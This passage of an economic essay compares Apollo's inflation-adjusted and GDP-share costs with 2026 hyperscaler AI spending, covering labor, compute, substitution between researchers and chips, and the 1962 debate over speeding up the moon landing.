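| Adjustment | What it compares | Apollo's cost in 2026 terms ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP deflator | Prices across the whole economy | about 195 |
| Consumer price index | Prices of what households buy | about 255 |
| NASA New Start Index | Prices of what NASA buys | about 320 |
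| GDP per person | Number of people's average yearly output | about 600 |
| Share of GDP | Fraction of the whole economy | 1,000–1,100 |

Apollo cost about as much as 6.6 million average Americans produced in a year. The same number of people now produce about $600 billion a year. The last row is higher because the population has grown from about 200 million to more than 340 million.

### Why published figures for Apollo disagree

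The Congressional Research Service put Apollo's cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while Arthur and colleagues put it at about $170 billion in 2005 dollars. The first figure should be larger because of inflation between 2005 and 2008. It is smaller partly because the service started from an incomplete total of $19.4 billion. The same calculation starting from $25.8 billion would have given about $130 billion.

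Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of index. The Congressional Research Service adjusted the Manhattan Project's costs with the GDP price index and seems to have done the same for Apollo. Arthur and colleagues used NASA's index, because NASA had based its projections on it. They calculated the cost of a smaller Apollo program with a single landing, which came to $100 billion by NASA's index but about $66 billion by the GDP index.

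Dreier likewise used NASA's index for most of his $309 billion, but his spreadsheet adjusts construction costs by production workers' pay. He converted each year's spending separately, which matters a lot because the program lasted fourteen years. By the CPI, the $25.8 billion would be worth about $290 billion today if NASA had spent it all in 1960, but only about $195 billion if NASA had spent it all in 1973.

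The Planetary Society's heading for the $309 billion figure gives 2025 as the base year, but the note below it gives 2020. The note must be left over from an earlier version, because Dreier's spreadsheet totals $298.2 billion in 2024 dollars, and one more year of inflation brings that to about $309 billion.

The spreadsheet also contains the largest published figure, $655.1 billion, which is Apollo's cost scaled to 2020 GDP, even though the column beside it uses 2024 dollars. This figure is 3.1% of American GDP in 2020, which was about $21 trillion. Apollo's yearly shares of GDP add up to 3.4% with the fiscal-year GDP figures in the 2009 budget tables, and to 3.1% with the government's revised calendar-year figures, which are somewhat higher. Dreier therefore probably used the revised figures, which is consistent with a base year of 2020.

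GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so the updated figure is $1.0 trillion to $1.1 trillion, depending on the GDP series used for the 1960s. Comparing $655 billion with 2026 spending therefore understates Apollo's GDP-scaled cost by more than a third. The spreadsheet's mismatched columns also make the GDP-scaled cost look a little over twice the inflation-adjusted cost, when in 2026 terms it is more than three times as much.

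### One year of AI spending beside Apollo

The next table uses $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' plans, for AI spending. That sum includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and it leaves out other companies' data centers.

| Measure | Apollo | Four hyperscalers in 2026 | AI divided by Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole program, 2026 dollars | $320 billion | $730 billion | 2.3 |
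| Peak year, 2026 dollars | $43 billion | $730 billion | 17 |
| Average year, 2026 dollars | $23 billion | $730 billion | 32 |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.50% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| Average yearly share of GDP | 0.24% | 2.3% | 9.5 |
| Cumulative share of GDP | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.7 |

The companies will spend more than twice as much in one year as NASA spent on all of Apollo, adjusted for inflation, but about two-thirds as much as a cumulative share of GDP. Sekhon's remark that AI has "dwarfed" Apollo's expenditures is therefore true in dollars, but not for a single year of capital spending as a share of GDP.

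Adjusting for inflation and comparing shares of GDP give different results because the economy has grown. After adjusting for inflation in NASA's prices, American GDP is more than three times what it was in 1966, so a project with the same inflation-adjusted cost takes up less than a third of the share of GDP it would have then. Adjusting for inflation is better for comparing how much work and material the money could buy, while shares of GDP are better for comparing how much of the country's output went to each effort.

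*How Much Is $646 Billion?*, by the investment firm Apollo Global Management (unconnected to the moon program), also puts AI spending at about 2% of GDP. It uses an earlier forecast of $646 billion for the year.

### Totals and yearly rates

Three rows of the table compare a yearly figure for Apollo with a yearly figure for AI, and another compares peak shares of GDP. The rows for the whole program and the cumulative share compare fourteen years of Apollo with one year of AI. This comparison is common but easy to misread, because it sets a total against an annual rate. Dividing the total by the rate gives the time AI spending takes to match Apollo. At their 2026 pace, the four companies spend Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost about every five months and match its cumulative share of GDP about every year and a half.

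Those statements are sound, but the 2.3 in the first row does not mean that the AI effort is 2.3 times the size of Apollo. It understates how intensely the companies are spending compared with Apollo, since their yearly spending is 17 times Apollo's in its peak year. It also leaves out everything the companies spent before 2026 and will spend afterward.

Apollo Global Management's list of comparisons mixes yearly amounts with values accumulated over time. Comparing a year of capital spending with Sweden's GDP is reasonable because both are yearly amounts, but comparing it with the value of the Danish stock market is not, because that value has built up over many years.

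Long programs can mislead in the opposite way. The Congressional Research Service found that federal energy research cost $118 billion from 1974 to 2008, more than the $98 billion it reported for Apollo. But energy research averaged about $3 billion a year over those 35 years, while Apollo averaged $7 billion. The service called this "an important distinction" and compared annual averages and peak years as well as totals.

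Apollo's total covers several years, so a fair comparison should add up several years of AI spending. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, or nearly 0.9% of GDP. Even if they had spent the same amount in 2025, the three years through 2026 would total nearly 4% of a year's GDP, more than Apollo's 3.4%. They spent much more in 2025, including about $114 billion in the third quarter alone. The claim that AI has not yet matched Apollo as a share of the economy is therefore true only if 2026 is counted alone.

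It may not hold for single years much longer. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be about 3% of GDP. In the central case of a Brookings Institution paper, American spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). An average year's share would then exceed Apollo's entire cumulative share. The scenario's $10.3 trillion total includes power systems as well as data centers and computers, and it depends on spending that companies have not yet committed to.

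### Imported hardware

Some economists object that AI spending looks larger relative to GDP than it should, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports when calculating it. James Hamilton made this point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), writing that AI investment contributed a lot to growth in the third quarter of 2026 but that the net effect was "more modest" because so much of the money went to imported goods.

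Imports matter a great deal for some questions, such as how much American labor the spending uses. An American company that buys a server made in Taiwan does not draw on American factory workers as NASA did when it bought a rocket stage from Boeing. But the country still has to pay for the server, either with exports now or by owing more to foreigners later. Spending on imports is therefore part of what Americans give up, even though the imported goods aren't part of what they produce.

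Epoch AI estimates that 70% of the spending is in the United States, which would reduce the 2026 share from 2.3% to 1.6% of GDP. Suppose also that all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, with 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centers. Even under the extreme assumption that all the equipment is imported and the data centers are entirely American, the domestic part would be about 0.56% of GDP, slightly above Apollo's peak of 0.50%.

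That calculation probably overstates the role of imports in one way, because part of the price of an imported Nvidia chip pays for design work in the United States. It understates their role in another, because data centers contain foreign electrical equipment. AI still ranks ahead of Apollo's peak if one counts only domestic production, but its lead could shrink from more than four times to almost nothing.

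### Chips that last six years

Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and its data centers between seven and forty years. Critics can reasonably say that buying a chip differs from building a railroad, which might carry trains for a century. A company has to keep replacing its chips to maintain its computing power.

The objection is weaker in the comparison with Apollo. NASA used most Apollo hardware only once. The lower stages of a Saturn V burned for a few minutes and fell into the ocean, and only the command module came back from the moon. AI servers last far longer. Both efforts also paid for long-lived buildings, and NASA still uses the space centers it built for Apollo.

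Spreading the cost of equipment over its life lowers the yearly figures at first. If the companies divided $730 billion as Alphabet divides its spending, about $475 billion would go to servers and networking equipment and $255 billion to data centers. Spread evenly over their expected lives, these would cost $85 billion to $115 billion a year, two to three times Apollo's peak year. But that covers only one year's purchases, and the annual charges add up as the companies buy more. If they kept buying $475 billion of servers every year, the annual charge for servers would reach $475 billion after six years.

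Spreading the cost this way suits measuring a company's profit. The full purchase price is a better measure of the labor and material that went into an effort in a given year, because builders use up those resources when they make the equipment. Apollo's accounts also used full prices.

### Private money that expects a return

Taxpayers had to pay for Apollo and had no prospect of getting their money back, whereas the hyperscalers' shareholders hope to earn a profit. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are watching for the spending to start producing returns. The four companies also pay for much of the construction out of existing revenue. According to Fitzgerald, their operating cash flow exceeded their capital spending by $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

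Share of GDP measures the resources used by Apollo and by AI investment equally well, because the source of the money does not affect how many resources a project uses. An electrician who wires a data center cannot wire a hospital that week, whether a shareholder or a taxpayer pays the wages.

The final cost does depend on the return, so nobody can calculate it yet for AI. If data centers built in 2026 eventually earn back their price and a normal profit, their owners will have postponed some spending but lost nothing, while if the demand never comes, they will lose most of the money. NASA sold almost nothing, so what it spent on Apollo was close to the program's final financial cost, whatever the landings were worth in knowledge or prestige. The 2.3% of GDP reliably measures what the companies are putting in, and it is the most they could lose from this year's purchases.

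Kennedy asked the public to bear a burden, while Amazon's managers are making an investment they expect to pay off, so the word "sacrifice" fits Apollo better than AI. Even if AI takes up a larger share of the economy, Apollo may still have been a greater burden on the people who paid for it.

### The case for share of GDP

Share of GDP is still the fairest single measure of how large a commitment each effort was. It compares each year's spending with what the country could have done that year, which is close to what Williamson and Cain mean by opportunity cost. It also avoids the need for a price index that works for both rockets in 1966 and AI chips in 2026, since no such index exists. NASA's index is mostly wages and only about 4% semiconductors, so it works well for Apollo but poorly for data centers.

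Using US GDP is harder to defend, because Apollo was an American government program, while the hyperscalers earn and spend money around the world. Goldman Sachs's estimates imply a world GDP of about $110 trillion, so AI investment of $730 billion is just under 0.7% of it. The United States produced a little more than a third of the world's output in the mid-1960s, so Apollo's peak was a little under 0.2% of world GDP. AI's share is between three and four times as large, compared with 4.6 times in the table.

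A richer country can also probably give up the same share of its income more easily. US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is about three times what it was in the mid-1960s, so AI spending may be less of a strain than Apollo was at the same share of GDP. There is no agreed way to calculate how much less.

Share of GDP also doesn't show which resources an effort uses. In fiscal 1966, Apollo cost 0.44% of GDP but employed roughly 4% of the country's scientists and engineers. An AI company can spend the same share of GDP mostly on chips and hire far fewer people, and a dollar spent on chips buys vastly more computing power than it did in 1966.

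## How can an effort made mostly of labor be compared with one made mostly of computing power?

Most of the money spent on Apollo paid for people's time, while most of the money spent on AI pays for chips and the buildings that hold them. Dollars are the only unit the two efforts share, but they are a flawed measure of both. A sudden increase in research spending pushes up researchers' pay, so the amount of work grows less than the spending does. Computing usually grows more than spending, because a dollar buys more of it each year.

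### How much of the money goes to people

Apollo took roughly 1.4 million to 1.7 million person-years of work. Aerospace workers earned an average of about $8,600 in 1966. At that rate, Apollo's wages came to between $12 billion and $15 billion, roughly half of its $25.8 billion cost. Labor makes up 83% of NASA's price index, which implies a larger share, presumably because the index counts more of the price of parts and services as labor.

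Three AI developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, spend more on computing than on everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for 2025 with newer ones from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

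| Company and period | Total expenses | Computing | Staff | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 70% | 30% with other costs | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 53% | 19% | 29% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 62% | 23% | 15% |

The 2025 row for Anthropic is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. The total for 2026 is revenue plus the operating loss. The "other" costs that year probably include fees to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that those companies' online marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

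OpenAI's accounts do not separate staff costs from computing costs as clearly. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It paid $10.59 billion of its research costs to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier that year (Cape Fear Advisors, *OpenAI, adding it up*). If all of that was for computing, computing made up at least 56% of OpenAI's research spending, and more if payments to other suppliers are included. Epoch AI estimates that in the last five months of 2025, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on running its models for users and about $1 billion on staff.

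Much of this computing serves customers, and leaving it out raises the share that goes to staff. If one counts only staff and research computing, staff made up 25% of the total at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic in 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for a similar 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four earlier models, GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. The split between staff and computing in research may therefore have changed less than the growth in data centers suggests, although the 2025 figures count all employees and Epoch AI counted only those who worked on the models.

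At Anthropic, personnel costs have lately grown faster than computing costs. Personnel costs rose 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $3.15 billion. Computing and infrastructure costs rose 283%, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. The company spent $4.30 on computing for every dollar of personnel costs in the first half of 2025 and $2.80 a year later. But share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in personnel costs. Without it, personnel costs would have slightly more than doubled, growing more slowly than computing costs.

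The wider technology industry has shifted further from labor toward equipment. According to Apricitas, US technology companies cut roughly 20,000 jobs over about a year, while the net value of their property and equipment rose by more than $215 billion.

### How many people work on AI?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Five labs of that size would employ 26,500 people. That total isn't comparable to NASA's well-known count of 400,000 for Apollo, because more than nine-tenths of the people in NASA's count worked for contractors and suppliers. An equivalent count for AI would include the people who build data centers and make chips.

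Those groups are harder to count, but spending gives a rough idea of their size. American builders put up about $42 billion of data centers a year, according to Apricitas. The US construction industry employs roughly one person for every $260,000 of building work, which would mean about 160,000 data center jobs. The real number may be lower because the buildings contain so much expensive electrical equipment, and some of the data centers have little to do with AI.

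Hardware takes far fewer people per dollar. Nvidia takes in $7.2 million of revenue per employee and the server maker Supermicro $5.6 million, according to Fried. If the four hyperscalers split their spending the way Alphabet does, they would spend about $475 billion on servers and networking equipment in 2026. At Nvidia's and Supermicro's revenue per employee, that would support 66,000 to 85,000 employees at firms that design chips or assemble servers.

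| Group working on AI | Rough number | Nearest group in NASA's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of five labs the size of Anthropic | 26,500 | NASA's own employees (34,300 in 1965) |
| Builders of US data centers | 160,000 | People paid from the construction budget (66,000 in 1964) |
| Chip designers and server makers | 66,000–85,000 | Makers of rockets and spacecraft |

These groups total 250,000 to 270,000 people, close to the 240,000 to 285,000 who worked on Apollo at its peak. The total leaves out workers at the factories that make the chips and memory, which Nvidia does not own. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees in 2024, though many of them worked on chips for phones and other products. Adding factory workers and the people who make generators, transformers and cooling equipment could bring the total to 400,000 or more.

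The largest group by headcount may be data labelers, who write and grade the examples that models learn from. Labeling companies have registered hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world. Many work only a few hours a week, so counting them all would inflate the total, just as counting everyone who ever held an Apollo job would. Hours worked would be a better measure, but the companies do not publish them.

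The labs' own staff are also a small part of the research field. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, most of them with several authors. That suggests at least tens of thousands of active researchers, though the exact number depends on whether it includes students and engineers who apply existing models.

AI therefore probably employs about as many people as Apollo did, or more, if one counts suppliers as NASA did. But spending on AI is 17 times that of Apollo's peak year, adjusted for inflation. Most of the difference comes from how much the suppliers sell per worker. Aerospace companies sold about $18,600 per worker in 1966, or roughly $190,000 in 2026 dollars by the consumer price index. Nvidia's sales per employee are nearly 40 times that amount. Even if each Nvidia employee cost the company $1 million a year, pay would be only about a seventh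 of its revenue, with the rest going to suppliers, taxes and profit.

### AI's claim on research talent

Apollo employed roughly 4% of the country's scientists and engineers. The United States now has at least seven million people in science and engineering occupations. Five labs the size of Anthropic would have 26,500 employees, less than half a percent of that total even if all of them were American scientists or engineers. By this measure, AI labs employ a much smaller share of the nation's technical talent than Apollo did, even though AI spending is a larger share of GDP.

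The measure doesn't show how narrow the labs' demand is. Apollo could use many kinds of engineers, including those who had been building missiles and aircraft. AI labs compete for people who know how to train large models, a skill few people had ten years ago. This competition has affected universities most. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Many of them joined companies other than the leading labs, so the figure reflects recruitment by industry as a whole. It also doesn't measure how much research the universities lost, because companies publish some of their work and give researchers far more computing power than universities can.

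Pay offers show the shortage more directly. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The largest offers went to a handful of people and do not reflect ordinary salaries. Still, Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 work out to at least $1.2 million a year per employee, if its workforce was no larger then than in September. That is about 13 times what the average aerospace worker earned in 1966, adjusted for consumer prices.

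### Why more dollars buy less extra research

Most research spending goes to salaries, and training more scientists takes years. When the government suddenly spends more, employers compete for existing scientists, and much of the new money raises pay instead of the amount of research. The economist Austan Goolsbee described this problem in a 1998 study of American government research spending.

Goolsbee compared federal research budgets with the earnings of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a government household survey. Earnings rose significantly when the budgets did, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore this effect on pay could overstate the benefit of government research spending by 30% to 50%. A program that appeared to add 100 units of research would then have added only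 67 to 77. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay their researchers more, so they could afford fewer of them.

Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers who cost $1 million each, and it raises its budget by 50%, to $150 million. If competition pushes the cost of a researcher up to $1.25 million, the lab can employ 120 researchers, 20% more than before.

Anthropic's accounts show a similar gap. If its workforce grew at a steady rate from the end of 2024 to September 2026, it grew about 2.7-fold a year. Personnel expenses grew 5.9-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so the cost per employee more than doubled. Payroll growth would therefore overstate the growth of Anthropic's effort by a factor of about two.

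Some of that increase has a different cause from the one Goolsbee studied. Most of the growth in Anthropic's personnel costs was share-based pay, and the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Shares granted in an ordinary offer could become very expensive on paper. The company may also have hired more senior people. High pay should eventually attract more people into the field.

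Goolsbee's effect is a smaller problem for AI than for Apollo in one respect, because staff account for a smaller share of AI's costs. Doubling pay raises a lab's total costs by 20% if staff make up a fifth of its expenses, but by 80% if they make up four-fifths.

### Why a dollar of computing keeps growing

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company with constant annual spending can buy about 30% more computing power each year. If its spending also grows by 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure did in 2025, the computing power it buys is multiplied by 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21 each year. The table shows a company that spends $100 billion in the first year. One unit of computing power is the amount that $1 billion buys in that year.

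| Year | Spending ($bn) | Computing power per dollar | Computing power bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 170 | 1.30 | 221 |
| 3 | 289 | 1.69 | 488 |
| 4 | 491 | 2.20 | 1,079 |
| 5 | 835 | 2.86 | 2,385 |

Spending grows about eightfold over the four years while computing power grows almost 24-fold, so a comparison based only on dollars would miss about two-thirds of the increase in computing power.

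The example is somewhat cautious, since the computing power of newly installed AI chips grew about 2.7-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One possible reason the example's growth figure is lower is that hyperscalers shifted spending from other equipment to AI chips, so spending on the chips rose faster than total capital expenditure.

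Apollo's budget supported fewer people over time. Between fiscal 1964 and 1967, the budget rose by about 7% while the estimated workforce fell by about 16%, partly because pay rose and partly because the program was moving from construction to making and testing hardware. By contrast, a flat budget for chips would have bought 2.2 times as much computing power after three years.

The price of computing usually falls, but in 2026 it rose. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip went up by about 30%, and thinks the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI signing up so much capacity. Apricitas found that computer prices were climbing at their second-fastest pace on record, with memory prices more than tripling in a year. This is much the same effect that Goolsbee found, with chips in place of scientists. Factories take years to build, so a rush of new money first raises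 the price of what existing factories make.

Anthropic had to pay such prices in the third quarter of 2026. By Sacra's figures, it spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, including $5.0 billion for capacity it rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this capacity cost "significantly more" than what it gets under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the same computing and infrastructure would have cost $8.2 billion under long contracts.

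How much computation a lab gets for its money also depends on how well it uses its chips. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Since most research computing goes to experiments, a lab's bill can rise faster than the number of operations it completes. Better software gets more work out of the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

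There is also no reason to expect results to grow in proportion to the number of operations. A lab that buys 24 times as much computing power may improve its models by a much smaller factor.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

Labs need both researchers and computing power, and the effect of increasing only one depends on how easily it can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which describes how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing and σ is 2, a lab will raise its ratio of computing to researchers by 2%. If σ is 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, and will not change the ratio.

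The usual formula for combining them is

R = (a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where R is research output, K is computing power, L is researchers' labor and a is the weight on computing. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab can get far by adding only one. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other. At exactly 1, where the formula takes a simpler form, a lab spends the same share of its budget on each input whatever their prices.

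Suppose computing power and researchers have equal weight, and a lab multiplies its computing power by ten without hiring anyone. With σ at 2.58, research output rises 4.6-fold. With σ at 1 it rises 3.2-fold, and with σ at 0.5 only 1.8-fold. In that last case, even unlimited computing power could at most double output. The same numbers apply if the lab multiplies its researchers by ten instead and keeps its computing power the same.

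An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), used an elasticity of 1 in its main model and then tested other values. Computing power grows faster than the number of scientists in that model, so if scientists are harder to replace than an elasticity of 1 implies, companies would do best to spend more on them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) from AI companies' spending and got two very different answers. Their first version, which uses labor and total research computing as the inputs, gave a σ of 2.58. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is what companies do when they can replace one input with the other.

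The other version of the model replaces total computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best models. As those models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share on computing. A company that keeps buying an input as it gets more expensive probably has no good alternative, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are close to perfect complements.

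The disagreement comes from what counts as a useful experiment, which can't be determined from the accounts. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can make up for a shortage of computing power with more ideas and more careful tests. If some problems appear only in very large models, ten times as many researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. Each is probably true of some research questions, in which case the real elasticity lies between the two estimates and changes as models grow.

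Anthropic's recent accounts do not fit either pattern neatly. Staff took a larger share of its spending in 2026 than in 2025, whereas the wage share fell in Whitfill and Wu's data. But Anthropic's figures cover one company, include sales staff and computing for customers, and depend heavily on the value of its shares. The price of renting chips was also rising. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how easily a lab could replace researchers with chips.

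For the comparison with Apollo, estimates of how well computing power can replace researchers matter more than the split in costs. If it can replace them, it makes sense to add the two together and count a lab with few employees and many chips as a very large research effort. If the two are complements, the total is misleading, because the scarcer input limits progress and extra spending on the other achieves little.

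### When the computers do the research

These estimates treat computing power as equipment for researchers, but in 2026 labs were also using it to do the researchers' work. According to Rolfes's investor note *Anthropic* (2026), the company used Claude to produce more than 80% of the code it added to its products, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

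Neither figure measures how much faster research went. Engineers can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, particularly if experiments still take weeks to run. Usage that doubles every month can also start from a low level. Anthropic nonetheless warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," as Rijo reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

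*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how such a replacement could work. It divides AI research into many tasks. Humans can do all of them, and copies of the best available AI, running on a fixed stock of computers, can do some. The tasks are complements, so progress on one cannot make up for neglect of another. Better technology lets the same computers do more research work, which the paper calls efficiency, and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do, which it calls capability.

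The difference matters because the tasks are complements. A lab that can run twice as many AI programmers will gain little if people still have to choose every experiment and that is the slowest step. Once the AI can also choose experiments, the extra copies become much more useful. The paper leaves out the computing power needed to run the experiments, though it cites Whitfill and Wu's finding that this could be a bottleneck. If so, a lab that automated all of its researchers' tasks might still have to wait for chips.

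Headcounts and payrolls are also less useful measures when AI does some of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of Claude had searched biological data for 21 hours, which helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. The copies ran for a total of about 20,000 hours, roughly what ten people work in a year. According to Sacra, they processed 210 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for text written by its Fable 5.1 model, those tokens would have cost at most $10,500.

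Ten person-years is an unreliable estimate of the agents' work, because one good biologist might have needed much less time or never found the enzymes at all. But NASA would have recorded such work as labor, because people would have done it. AI companies record it under computing, along with the cost of training models and answering customers. Employee counts therefore leave out a growing part of the labs' research workforce, and the labs do not publish how much of their computing goes to AI systems doing research.

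## Could more money have put Americans on the moon sooner?

More money might have brought the landing forward by a few months if NASA had received it early, but the agency's leaders disagreed about that. In the fall of 1962, President Kennedy asked what a faster program would cost, and his officials estimated the cost of four landing dates between late 1966 and late 1968. Kennedy kept to the existing plan, so nobody tested their estimates. NASA was then aiming for late 1967 but landed in July 1969.

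### Holmes, Webb and the extra $400 million

Brainerd Holmes ran NASA's human spaceflight office, and by the summer of 1962 he thought Apollo was short of money. Contractors' estimates had risen since NASA drew up its budget for fiscal 1963, which began that July, and Holmes wanted about $400 million more for the year. He talked publicly about speeding up the program, but he privately feared that the existing schedule would slip without the money, according to historian Dwayne Day in NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*.

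James Webb, NASA's administrator, refused to ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation, which adds money partway through a fiscal year, or to take the money from the agency's other programs. Holmes complained to reporters and members of Congress. He apparently also raised the matter with Kennedy when the president toured NASA's centers in September, according to the space historian John Logsdon's *Project Apollo: Americans to the Moon*. On October 9 Holmes asked Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager, for the supplemental appropriation, but Seamans also refused. He thought the existing funds were enough for a landing in 1967, Apollo Explorer reports. An article in *Time* made the quarrel public in November, though the magazine's editors had cut a line in which Holmes called Webb "the major stumbling block" to reaching the moon.

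Congress had just doubled NASA's budget from $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion and would soon consider Webb's request for $6.2 billion. Seamans (2005), in *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, recalls that he, Webb and Hugh Dryden, the deputy administrator, expected Congress to balk at a further increase. They also doubted that NASA could grow any faster without becoming inefficient.

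Webb also thought contractors would take advantage of a rush. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn V, though NASA planned for 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on the Gemini spacecraft, but Webb allowed it $16 million.

Taking the money from other programs would have done a lot of damage. In his letter of November 30, Webb told Kennedy that $400 million was the whole year's budget for the university program and all major hardware and flights outside the lunar program. Canceling them would have ended work on weather satellites and planetary probes but saved only a small part of the $400 million, because much of the year's work was already under way.

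### Four landing dates and their prices

Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, set out the choices in a *Memorandum for the President* dated November 13. The table gives his yearly figures in billions of dollars, with totals added. The figures are for new obligational authority, the amount Congress would allow NASA to commit, and cover the whole lunar program, including Gemini and the robotic probes.

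| Target date | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1966, crash program | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1967, NASA's plan | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |

On these figures, landing six months earlier than planned would have cost almost nothing extra. NASA would have needed about $425 million more in 1963 but about $200 million less in each of 1965 and 1966. Holmes, however, told Kennedy that spending in the later years would be the same on either schedule, so the full $425 million would have been an added cost of about 3%.

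Moving the target up another six months, from mid-1967 to late 1966, would have cost much more, adding $1.8 billion, or 12%. Webb had given Kennedy an even higher estimate two weeks earlier, in a letter dated October 29 (NASA, 1962). He expected a crash program to cost about $900 million more in 1963, $800 million more in 1964, and 10% to 15% more over the following three years. In Bell's table, those three years cost barely 1% more. Applying Webb's percentages to Bell's figures gives an overall increase of 16% to 19%.

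The late-1968 option looks cheapest mainly because the table stops at fiscal 1967, which ended on June 30, 1967, almost a year and a half before that landing and several months before the late-1967 landing in NASA's own plan. If NASA had kept spending at the 1967 rate until it landed, the late-1967 plan would have cost about $16 billion and the late-1968 plan nearly $18 billion. Spending would probably have tapered off, so the gap would have been smaller. But a year later, Bell's staff concluded that stretching out the program would raise its total cost by at least $200 million, because NASA would have to pay its engineers and other overhead for longer. The Bureau of the Budget's draft review of November 1963 estimated that a delay of one or two years would save only $100 million to $200 million in fiscal 1965.

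The cheapest schedule was therefore probably between the fastest and the slowest. Bell called the mid-1967 date the "optimum" in his memorandum but recommended NASA's existing plan. An earlier date would have required Congress to approve extra money in the middle of the year, and American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was building a rocket big enough for a landing. He also warned Kennedy to treat every date as a planning target, since experience suggested it could slip by as much as a year.

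### What a crash program would have required

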